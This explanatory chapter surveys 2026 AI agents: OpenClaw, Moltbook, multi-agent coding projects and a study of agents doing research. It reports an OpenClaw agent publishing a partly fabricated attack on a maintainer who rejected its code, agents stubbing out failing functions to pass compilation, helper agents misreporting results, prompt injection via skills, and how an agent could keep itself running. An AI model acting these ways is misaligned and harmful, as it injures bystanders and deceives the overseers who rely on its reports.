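Andon Labs has begun copying its real businesses into simulations, which it calls "digital clones". As ZenML explains, real businesses don't allow repeated trials, and models may detect that an ordinary simulation isn't real. With a clone of the café, Andon Labs could give two models the same stock, staff messages and bank balance and compare what they ordered. It would still have to guess how customers would respond to a menu the real café had never offered.

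## Early 2026: always-on agents that post in public

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that connects a language model to its user's files, accounts and messaging apps, and calls the model at regular intervals to check whether anything needs doing. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025 as Warelay. It became widely known in late January 2026, and by early March about 247,000 GitHub users had starred it. Staff watched the agents in the AI Village and Andon Labs' shops, but anyone could start an OpenClaw agent at home, and many people let theirs post in public.

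### What OpenClaw added to Auto-GPT

Both programs run on the user's computer and usually send their text to a model on a company's servers. The programs differ in what the agent can access, what it keeps and when it runs.

| | Auto-GPT, April 2023 | OpenClaw, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The user launches a run | A message, a timer or a scheduled job |
| What ends it | The model outputs "task complete", or a person stops it | Each turn ends, but the next one follows |
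| Access | Web search, files, Python, Twitter | The email, calendar, chat and other accounts that the user connects |
| Memory | Erased at each start by default, apart from saved files | Files that carry over between sessions |
| New abilities | A fixed list of commands | Skills, which are folders of added instructions |

The memory files are ordinary text. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Agent workspace*, AGENTS.md contains operating instructions and SOUL.md describes the agent's persona, tone and boundaries. The scaffold loads both in every session. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from the research group Bau Lab, points out that changing an agent's behaviour doesn't require compiling or deploying anything. Someone edits a sentence, and the agent uses the new version in its next session. The agent can also edit the files itself.

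A skill is a set of instructions for a particular job, such as using a certain tool, and users can install skills written by strangers. Cisco's security researchers tested one and found that it secretly sent the user's data elsewhere. Even without a bad skill, an agent that reads email is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in a message as if they came from its user.

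An agent with broad access can surprise its user even when nobody is attacking it. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and connect to websites for agents. He later found that it had created a dating profile for him and was screening possible matches, which he had not asked it to do. He said the profile didn't reflect him authentically.

### How a timer creates a standing objective

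OpenClaw's scheduled turn is called a heartbeat. As OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* explains, the scaffold calls the model every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins. The standard prompt tells the model to read a checklist named HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, and not repeat old tasks from earlier chats. If nothing needs attention, the model should reply HEARTBEAT_OK. In outline:

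```
every 30 minutes, or when a message arrives:
    history = standing files + earlier conversation
              + the new message or the heartbeat prompt
    run the ordinary agent loop until the model stops calling tools
    if the reply is HEARTBEAT_OK:
        show the user nothing
```

The inner loop still ends when the model stops calling tools, but this no longer ends the job. Suppose the agent that was looking for a room in Leeds has the line "check whether the hall has replied" on its checklist. It will check the inbox 48 times a day, so it can pick up a reply that takes two days to arrive. After the hall has confirmed the booking, the agent may keep checking until someone deletes the line.

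A vaguer line, such as "find us a cheaper hall", has no natural end, because there may always be another venue to write to. The user may have had one evening in mind, but the timer turns the line into an objective that the agent takes up again every half hour. The agent doesn't need a long plan to keep going, because it only has to respond to whatever has changed since the last heartbeat.

A timer makes up for one weakness of earlier agents, which often declared a job finished too soon. It doesn't improve the model's judgement, and an agent that misunderstands its checklist can repeat the same mistake up to 48 times a day.

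Users can restrict heartbeats to certain hours or give each task its own interval. If the checklist file is empty, OpenClaw skips the model call, but if the file is missing, the model still runs and decides what to do. By default, OpenClaw doesn't forward the reply to the user's chat apps, so the user might not hear about what the agent did. The user can also tell the agent to update the checklist whenever it goes stale, in which case the model writes some of its own future instructions.

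Waking a model this often can be expensive. If the main conversation has grown to 100,000 tokens, the model reads 4.8 million tokens a day over 48 heartbeats. At Claude Opus 5.5's ordinary input price of \$4 per million, that costs \$19.20 a day, even if nothing has happened. With Anthropic's one-hour cache, reading the same text would cost about \$1. OpenClaw can also run each heartbeat in a fresh session containing only the checklist. This is much cheaper, but the model can't see the earlier conversation, which might explain what a checklist item means.

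OpenAI, which Steinberger joined in February, launched Dots, a commercial version of the idea, on 29 September 2026. Its *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything", and Shipper's *Vibe Check* (2026) compares them to OpenClaw. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) reports that each dot runs on GPT-6 Astra, has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps.

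Between assigned tasks, a dot does research on its own initiative, but only through read-only connections. If the user forgot to send an invoice, the dot might notice and prepare it for approval. Users can also set rules for which actions a dot may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take. A dot can therefore have a standing objective without having permission to act on it. How well these limits protect other people depends on the rules users choose, and a user who tires of approving messages can choose looser ones.

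### Moltbook and its two million agents

In late January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote there, while people may only watch. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that the site has over two million registered agents and that no human users take part in their interactions.

Both claims need qualification. The security company Wiz, which found Moltbook's database exposed on the internet, reported that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 agents per person. A short script can register thousands of accounts, so the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents were active.

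It is also hard to keep people out. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) explains that agents use the site through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests directly. The server can check that a request includes a valid account key, but not who chose the words. A person can write a post and send it with an agent's key, dictate a post to an agent, suggest a topic, or leave everything to the heartbeat, and the resulting posts may look the same.

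404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* describes a "huge amount" of activity on Moltbook that was clearly human but presented as impressive AI behaviour. Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that 54% of the site's activity came from people masquerading as bots. He adds that it is unclear whether these people prompted their agents or posted by hand. Either way, a striking post on Moltbook is weak evidence of what agents do when left alone.

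Most of the posts were less striking. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) covers the site's first three and a half days. In that time, 93.5% of comments received no reply, and more than a third of messages were exact copies of a few templates that had spread across the site. Accounts that received a reply seldom replied back. Some comments were only hours old when data collection ended and might have received replies later. But the short observation period doesn't explain the copies, which a simple program could have posted without a language model.

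Upvotes were also distributed very unevenly. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, so the average post in that group received about 259 times as many as the average post outside it.

*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found some signs that they responded to each other. Agents posted more after one of their posts got many upvotes, and their later posts moved further from their declared personas. Hostile posts early in a thread made later replies more hostile, though agents tended to drop out of a quarrel rather than escalate it. The data don't show that upvotes alone caused the extra posting, because an owner who saw a post succeed may have told the agent to write more like it.

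Meta acquired Moltbook in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026), a later study of the site.

A closed simulation avoids the problem of people posing as agents. Emergence World, a company study, placed ten agents in each of its simulated towns for about fifteen days and compared towns that ran on different models. Agents in the same town influence each other, as the spread of hostility on Moltbook suggests, so a town of ten agents is closer to one trial than to ten, and the study had too few runs to rank the models with any confidence.

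The study's count of 683 recorded offences is hard to interpret for the same reason. It averages about 4.6 offences per agent per day across ten agents and fifteen days, but one agent could commit most of a town's offences, or provoke the others into committing theirs. The total therefore doesn't show how a typical agent behaves.

### A rejected contribution to Matplotlib

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a request to add a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, closed the request. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him.

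Shambaugh had ordinary reasons for the refusal. Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new code contributions, to spare its volunteers work. The task was also labelled "Good first issue", meaning that it was reserved for newcomers. Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to make the change himself, because he wanted a new programmer to learn from it. (The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth making at all.)

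In a post of about 1,100 words, the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice and gatekeeping, claiming he had closed the request because he had decided AI agents weren't welcome. The agent had researched him online, but it made up some of what it published. It later posted an apology but left the original post up.

Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw about the dispute sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. This is only his impression, but it suggests that the post persuaded some readers. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using made-up quotations attributed to Shambaugh. It admitted that an AI tool had invented them, and withdrew the article.

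The agent needed only five steps: read the refusal, look up its target, write a post, publish it and add a link to the discussion. Errors have little chance to build up over so few steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, all five succeed about 77% of the time.

An agent can damage someone's reputation even if it gets its facts wrong, and a false accusation may do more damage than a true one. In METR's phishing test, by contrast, researching the wrong person spoiled the whole attempt, because the email had to convince its target. The unreliability that stops agents from running a shop therefore does little to protect people from attacks on their reputation.

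### The agent's instructions and its operator

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack and called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. Shambaugh published the operator's statement with the agent's SOUL.md, and The Decoder also reported the operator's account.

According to the statement, the operator told the agent to set up scheduled reminders for almost everything, including finding projects, fixing bugs, submitting the fixes, checking for mentions of itself and responding. The operator also told it to blog frequently, so that they could follow its work without receiving messages. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies having ordered the attack or read it before publication, and says they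 responded to the complaints only by telling the agent to act more professionally.

The agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer that can't reach its owner's files. This setup is sensible for anyone running OpenClaw, but it protected only the operator's data. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

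SOUL.md described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not let humans or AI intimidate it. One line read "Don't stand down." The file also had rules against being an asshole and leaking private information, and described everything else as "fair game". It contained no instruction to harm anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

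OpenClaw's default SOUL.md invites the agent to update the file as it learns who it is. The operator didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared, so the agent may have written or changed them. In the AI Village, a model rewrote a note about which threads to avoid into a warning of "context collapse". A similar change in SOUL.md would matter more, because the scaffold loads that file in every session as a description of how the agent should behave.

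Shambaugh considers three explanations and gives his odds for each.

| Explanation | Odds | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without direction | 75% | It worked day and night, and the post fits its SOUL.md | Nobody can verify the operator's account or the file |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator could message the agent at any time and was slow to come forward | The agent apologised and attacked nobody else |
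| A person was pretending to be an agent | 5% | Nothing like this had happened before, and many people posed as agents on Moltbook | The research and long posts came too quickly for a person |

The log of the agent's activity on GitHub is the best independent evidence. Shambaugh used it to show that the account was active for 59 hours without a long break, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. This makes it very unlikely that a person was doing everything by hand. It is much weaker evidence of whether the operator suggested the attack, because one short message would have left the same pattern. The 75% figure is Shambaugh's own judgement, and he argues that it makes little practical difference whether the operator ordered the attack, because if so, harassing someone this way takes one sentence and is hard to trace.

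A more capable model might have handled the refusal better, but it could also have published the post, because the agent had permission to publish and nobody checked the post first. The AI Village's later approval rule would have stopped it, and so would an operator who read the draft.

### What posting adds to an agent's power

At Claude Opus 5.5's output price, a post as long as the attack on Shambaugh costs about three cents to write, and a thousand of them cost about $30. Any OpenClaw user can therefore afford to generate posts in bulk, which suggests that volume alone doesn't bring much influence.

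Getting attention is much harder. ChaosGPT tweeted its threats to 19 followers, and the AI Village's agents posted thousands of comments on networks where hardly anyone was likely to donate. On Moltbook, most comments got no reply. Producing more text doesn't help much when other agents are doing the same, because readers have no more time than before.

The Matplotlib agent had no following, but it reached readers by posting its link in a discussion that Shambaugh and his colleagues were already reading. Press coverage and Shambaugh's replies then brought the post many more readers, partly because the case was new. Such attacks will probably get less coverage as they become common, but a post may still harm its victim if an employer searches for their name.

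Agents are also limited by their accounts. Sites banned or suspended the AI Village's agents, and an agent that loses an account has to start again with a new one, which often has few followers and little reputation. People can get around this by lending an agent their own accounts, which OpenClaw is designed to let them do. A post from a person's account also reaches that person's friends, who trust it more because it comes from someone they know.

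An agent needs more trust to raise money than to spread an accusation. Donors have to believe that the charity will get their money, but readers can repeat an accusation without spending anything and only have to find it plausible. This may help explain why an unknown agent could win over some commenters in days, while the Village's much larger effort in 2026 raised $510.

The best evidence that models could have more influence comes from conversations. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The Village's poor fundraising therefore shouldn't be attributed to a general inability of language models to persuade people.

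But the result starts from a person who is already in a conversation, which is what an agent posting in public usually lacks. The number of donors is roughly

people who see the appeal × share who start talking × share of those who give.

Suppose a canvasser speaks to 100 people and 10 of them donate. An agent three times as persuasive would get 30 donors from 100 conversations. But if 10,000 people scroll past the agent's post and one in a thousand replies, it has only 10 conversations and can expect 3 donors. It gets fewer donors than the canvasser because having so few conversations outweighs its greater persuasiveness.

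The calculation is very different for a company whose chatbot already talks to millions of people, or for a campaign with a long list of supporters. They already have an audience, and a model can hold thousands of conversations at once, unlike a canvasser, so persuasive skill is a much larger part of what they lacked. An unknown agent could try to build an audience by messaging people one at a time, but it would need accounts that sites don't suspend and strangers willing to answer.

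## 2026: projects of several days, in software and in research

A programming agent can write code, run it and find out within minutes whether it works, so it needs much less from other people than an agent that posts in public and depends on strangers to read, reply or donate. In 2026 programmers used this quick feedback to keep agents working on a single project for one or two weeks, in a loop hardly more complicated than Auto-GPT's. Some produced large, working programs. Agents that spent six days on open research questions, where no program could check the answer, did much worse.

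### One prompt, repeated

The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for programmers, traces the method to an article that the engineer Geoffrey Huntley published in mid-2025. Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, named it after a naive and eager child in *The Simpsons*. In its simplest form, the scaffold around the coding assistant is one line:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
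```

This starts Claude Code with the text in PROMPT.md, waits for it to finish, and starts it again with the same text. Each pass begins with an empty context, so only files carry information from one pass to the next. The prompt tells the model to read the specifications and a list of unfinished work, implement the most important item, run the tests for that part, and update the list. If the tests pass, the agent saves the new version in git, a version control system that records changes and can restore earlier versions.

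Auto-GPT ran until the model output "task complete". This scaffold starts another pass even when the model declares the job finished. Handling one item per pass also keeps the context short, which helps because Huntley found that results get worse as the context fills up.

Short passes also reduce rereading. In the earlier example of 200 steps that each add 1,000 tokens, the model reads 20.1 million tokens. If the scaffold restarts the agent every 20 steps, the model reads 1,000 × 20 × 21/2 = 210,000 tokens per pass, or 2.1 million over ten passes. It also has to reread the plan and specifications at each step. If these take up 10,000 tokens, they add 2 million over the 200 steps, for a total of 4.1 million.

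Huntley calls the tests "backpressure" because they reject faulty code before later passes build on it. They didn't catch everything. The model tended to write placeholder code that compiled but did very little. Sometimes it searched for an existing function, missed it and wrote a second one. Huntley occasionally woke up to code that no longer compiled, and had to decide whether to restore an old version or write new prompts to rescue the current one. He also threw out the list of unfinished work several times and had the agent write a new one. He made one of the mistakes himself, defining the same keyword in two conflicting ways in his specification, and took a month to notice.

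Anthropic published a more orderly version in November 2025. As AI Engineer (2026) describes it, a first agent turns a request such as "build a Slack clone" into a list of features, each marked as passing or failing its tests. Agents in later sessions can then look up what is missing instead of guessing whether the program is finished.

Those flags are only as reliable as the tests they are based on, and some qualities have no test. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre, especially in visual design, so it had a second agent judge the work by opening the program in a browser and clicking through it. In one comparison, an agent working alone built a video game maker that looked fine, but the games didn't respond to the controls. A version with a planner and a separate evaluator produced playable games but cost more than 20 times as much.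 The evaluator also needed a lot of tuning, because at first it would find a real fault, dismiss it as unimportant and approve the work.

### A C compiler by sixteen agents

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write one for the language C, from scratch and without internet access. It had to be able to compile the kernel of the Linux operating system, a very large program. He published the results in February 2026 in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, producing 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000.

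Each agent ran in an endless loop like Huntley's, and no agent was in charge. To claim a job, an agent put a text file with the job's name into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same job, git forced the second agent to choose a different one. When an agent finished, it merged its work with the other agents' changes and deleted the file. A new session then started.

Running sixteen agents in parallel worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could choose a different one. Getting the Linux kernel to run, however, was a single pass-or-fail test. All sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so they achieved little more than one agent would have.

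Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel ran, the bug wasn't in that selection. If it failed, the agent could hand some of those files back to GCC and try again. Halving the suspects each time narrows 1,024 files down to one in ten builds, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The agents could now work on different bugs in different files. (Some failures occurred only when two particular files were combined, and finding those took a further search.)

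The agents worked without active supervision, and Carlini sees the result as a sign that teams of agents can build whole, complex projects on their own. But he put most of his effort into the tests and their feedback. He kept test output to a few lines, since long logs fill the context, and had the tests run on a small sample by default, since the agents would otherwise spend hours on them. Near the end, when new features kept breaking old ones, he added stricter checks on every change.

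The finished compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But the programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. It can't replace an ordinary compiler for every project, and its own assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still faulty. It relies on GCC to compile the code for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but didn't fully succeed.

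In a review summarised by Willison (2026), Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler tools, was generally impressed by the code. He argued that automating the writing of code makes design and judgement more important.

The model mattered as well as the loop and the tests. Carlini had given the same project to earlier models in the Claude 4 series, and the first of them could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5's compiler passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Only Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux.

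### Half a million lines in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated all 535,496 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from Zig to Rust between 3 and 14 May. Sumner created Bun and wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks, and Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. The agents used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was reporting on his own employer's model.

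He first spent about three hours in discussion with the model, which produced a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and translated three files as a trial before starting on all 1,448. The job took about 50 workflows, each a loop for one kind of work, such as translating files, fixing compiler errors or repairing failed tests. Typically, one agent wrote the code, two others with separate contexts looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. Up to 64 agents ran at once.

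The first full run went wrong after two minutes, when agents began using git commands that undid each other's work. Later, when agents were told to get all the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stubs. Sumner spent most of the eleven days reading the output for problems like these. When he found one, he changed the workflow instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

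The agents had a better check on their work than in most software projects, because Bun's tests were written in TypeScript and could run unchanged on the new version. The Linux suite had 60,624 tests. In the two days after the first complete run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23, and a day and a half later every test on Linux passed. Sumner merged the new code once it also passed on macOS and Windows, with no tests skipped or deleted.

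The project cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or 31 cents per line of the original code. That includes a large discount for cached tokens, which made up 92% of the tokens the model read. Sumner estimates that the same job would have taken three engineers a year, which is plausible for a codebase of that size but untested.

Even this large set of tests missed some faults. By July, Sumner knew of 19 things that had worked in the old version but broke in the new one, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks almost the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished releases, so the program worked for its developers but failed for users. In another, an agent had left a placeholder number in the code that cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit some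 real projects exceeded. About 4% of the Rust code is still in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't guarantee correct use of memory.

Sumner says Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since June. Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports this. In July, other users could get the Rust version only as a preview.

### Six days on an unpublished question

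A C compiler has to accept the same programs as other compilers, and the new Bun had to behave like the old one. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a job without such a standard. They asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers for a central question from each, then had agents investigate the questions and write their own papers. The answers weren't online or in the model's training data. Those researchers, who had worked on the questions for months, graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

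The first question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits that researchers can measure and then adjust by changing the model's weights. The second was how to build a warning system for models that make predictions from tables of data. The system should raise an alarm only when a change in the data makes the predictions substantially worse.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had its own computer, web access, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional credit for renting graphics processors. The team extended the original five-day deadline to six days. The agents could send drafts to three outside reviewing tools and to another agent that saw only the paper and the conference's review form.

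| Criterion | Personality traits | Warning system |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

The technical work went better than expected. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and published code to reproduce the results. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators surveyed had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked their results. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time.

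Both sets of authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but problems arose when the agents tested them. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, having tried only the first of three. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, based mostly on tests with data it had artificially altered. It then argued that no approach of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a huge leap" and compared it to claiming a proof from a few examples.

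Neither agent started over, though both had more than 100 hours left at that point. Both used helpers constantly, but they rarely gave the question to a helper with a clean context. They did rerun experiments and add checks to the approach they had already chosen.

The agents also made poor use of good criticism. Their own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, and many of its objections matched those of the human reviewers. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, noticed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The reviews mixed serious objections with many trivial ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. When one outside tool was much more lenient than the others, both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

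One agent used just over a third of its $3,000 budget and the other about 40%. They could check their spending and the time at any moment, and their instructions encouraged them to use what was left. Even so, one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents have a poor sense of how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work far more slowly.

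The agents also neglected other instructions. They acknowledged the rules about time for exploration early on but later ignored them. Only one agent used its paid credit for the best reviewing tool. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, and NeurIPS rejects papers longer than nine pages without reviewing them.

### Objections to the study

Kirgis and colleagues accept that two papers are a small sample, but argue that reading a few runs closely can reveal why agents fail, which a benchmark score can't. They saw similar failures in five runs, including two early trials, though all five used the same two questions. Agents might do better at other kinds of research, such as adding one modest step to an existing method.

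The reviewers also knew that a machine had written the papers, and had answered the same questions themselves, which may well have affected the scores. In a side comment, Africa complained that the personality paper "basically misses the point of our paper", although the agent that wrote it hadn't read Africa's paper. The team replies that the papers were clearly bad, and has released the reviews and much of the other material for others to judge. The reviewing agents' reports are better evidence, because these agents had no paper of their own to defend and still made many of the same criticisms. They were milder, however, and mostly returned a "weak reject". Since both papers were poor, the study can't show whether these agents would have recognised a good one.

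OpenClaw may also have held the model back. A bug forced the team to reset one agent 14 times and the other five, and each reset lost some context. The two papers were about equally bad, so the resets probably weren't decisive. To test the scaffold further, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Unlike in the first attempt, the agent found a dataset with real changes in it, but it made many of the same mistakes. It also had the opposite problem with money. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

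Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some. It couldn't use Fable 5, the model behind the Bun translation, because Anthropic limits that model's abilities in advanced AI research. In the study's early trials, Opus 4.8 produced much worse papers with its reasoning turned off.

Some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they say this could have influenced the design. They recruited collaborators with other views. Before the experiment, these collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that the agents would produce a paper that reviewers would at least weakly accept.

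### Is checkability the difference?

The most obvious explanation is that agents finish large projects when a machine can check the work, but the projects also differed in other ways. Wiblin (2026) lists the gap between tasks a machine can check and messier ones among the biggest open questions in forecasting human-level AI.

| | C compiler | Bun | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Opus 4.6 | Fable 5 (pre-release) | Opus 4.8 |
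| Spent on the model | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 | Under $1,500 each |
| Model for the result | Existing C compilers | The old version of Bun | None |
| Help during the run | Better tests and feedback | Supervision by one engineer | Technical repair, more time, a request for clearer writing |

Opus 4.8, which wrote the poor papers, is newer than the model that wrote the compiler, so a weaker model can't explain their quality. A lack of money is also an unlikely explanation, because the agents spent less than half of their budget.

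Human help is harder to rule out. Carlini and Sumner noticed when their agents were going wrong and changed the loop, while Kirgis and colleagues deliberately gave no advice on the research. A supervisor who told the agents on the first day that their data were too thin might have got much better papers. A person would then have made the most important judgement, but that was also true of the software projects, where a person decided what to build and how to test it.

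The compiler project shows that agents can fail even when they have an exact target and a simple way to measure it. Linux allows 32 kilobytes for the code that starts a PC, and the agents' version took up more than 60. The compiler's output also stayed slow, although speed is easy to measure.

A useful check also has to show where the problem is. The kernel test was completely reliable from the start, but sixteen agents made little progress until Carlini found a way to trace failures to particular files. In the Bun project, one change to the code's structure produced about 16,000 compiler errors, but each error identified a place to fix. The criticism "Limited experiments don't support this conclusion" is just as valid, but it doesn't specify which experiment to run instead. Kirgis and colleagues cite a similar result from Epoch AI, in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times,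 keeping notes on the lessons, and didn't improve. The outcome of a game is clear, but it may not show which of a hundred moves was the mistake.

Other evidence suggests that better feedback can help even without a test. Anthropic wrote four criteria for good web design, had one agent score another's pages against them, and told the designing agent to decide after each round whether to refine its approach or switch to a new one. In the tenth round of work on a museum website, the designing agent abandoned a polished but ordinary page and built a three-dimensional gallery that visitors could walk through. Neither research agent made a change that drastic. However, this is a single striking example, and redoing a web page takes much less work than redoing a week of experiments.

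In *OneDayAgent*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent with and without a checking step on 104 everyday jobs, such as preparing a report from several files. Without the check, the average score was 77.1%. When a model compared the result with the original request and sent faults back for repair, the average rose to 80.4%. The number of jobs that scored zero fell from nine to two, while the number with full marks barely changed. The check seems to have caught complete failures without improving work that was already good. A model also graded the jobs, so these gains may overstate the improvement a person would notice.

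So ease of checking probably explains much of the difference, especially where the checks divide a large job into small repairs. A cleaner experiment would give the same agents two similar software projects with the same budget, one with a full set of tests and the other with only a reviewer's opinion.

### Claims about agents doing research

AI companies have reported better results than Kirgis and colleagues did, usually on a different kind of work. The study lists several experiments from 2026 in which agents beat human experts at improving results on a fixed measure. At Prime Intellect, agents found faster ways to train a small language model. At Anthropic, they found better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. These are real research problems, but people had chosen the measure in advance.

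Anthropic also points to Claude's rising success rate in Claude Code sessions that it classes as "open-ended". A language model judged whether each session succeeded, which is a reason for caution because Anthropic has found that such evaluators tend to be generous to other models' work. A coding session with a user is also much smaller than a research project. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document on GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities and safety doesn't mention this. The claim could easily be true, because it concerns researchers' time, and the agents in the study also did all of the engineering.

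A few developers have sent machine-written papers to ordinary conference reviewers. In 2025 one of three papers by Sakana's AI Scientist scored above the acceptance threshold for a workshop, and the company Intology reported a paper accepted at a major language conference, with people helping to prepare the manuscript. Reviewing involves a lot of luck, though. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected on a second try. Suppose a weak paper has a chance *a* of acceptance. The chance that at least one of *n* such papers gets in is

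1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, submitting ten gives a 65% chance of at least one acceptance. An acceptance therefore means little unless the developer also reports how many papers it submitted.

How much faster research becomes depends on the share of it that agents can do. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, apply Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If agents speed up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s* and leave the rest unchanged, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

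1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Kirgis and colleagues argue that even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts of AI research that suit AI would make only a small difference overall. With that speed-up, the work would go about twice as fast if those parts take half of the researchers' time, and about nine times as fast if they take 90%. The argument therefore holds only if checkable work is a small enough share of AI research, and they acknowledge that they don't know how large the share is.

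## 2026: whether an agent can keep itself running

The agents that wrote the C compiler and the research papers depended on people throughout. People paid for the tokens, and Kirgis and colleagues had to reset one research agent 14 times. An agent with a goal that takes years might lose this support, because its operator could lose interest, run out of money or decide to switch it off. The agent would then have to keep itself running or stop.

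### What an agent needs

Kinniment and colleagues designed their 2023 tests around an agent's ability to keep itself running. To do this, an agent needs computing power, money to pay for it, accounts for receiving and spending the money, a model to call, and a way to restart after a failure. In real deployments, people have supplied most of these, as Andon Labs did for its shops.

The need to restart after a crash is easy to overlook when someone is there to do it. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each day of failing in a way it can't repair. Its chance of still running after a year is 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.6%. If a second copy runs on another server and each can restart the other within the day, the agent stops only when both fail on the same day. The chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, which raises the agent's chance of lasting a year to 96%. This calculation assumes that the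 failures are independent, but two copies that pay with the same card will both stop when the card expires.

### Renting a model or running a copy

Most agents, including Luna and the Village's agents, call a model on a company's servers. The scaffold can run on a cheap computer, but every model call goes to the company. If the company closes the account, the next call fails and the loop stops, though the agent's notes survive. An operator can make the agent harder to stop by opening accounts with several companies, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, although each company can still close the account it provides.

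Access to a model can also end for reasons unrelated to the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that testing of Claude Fable 5 on 240 freelance projects stopped after 218 when the US government restricted access to the model.

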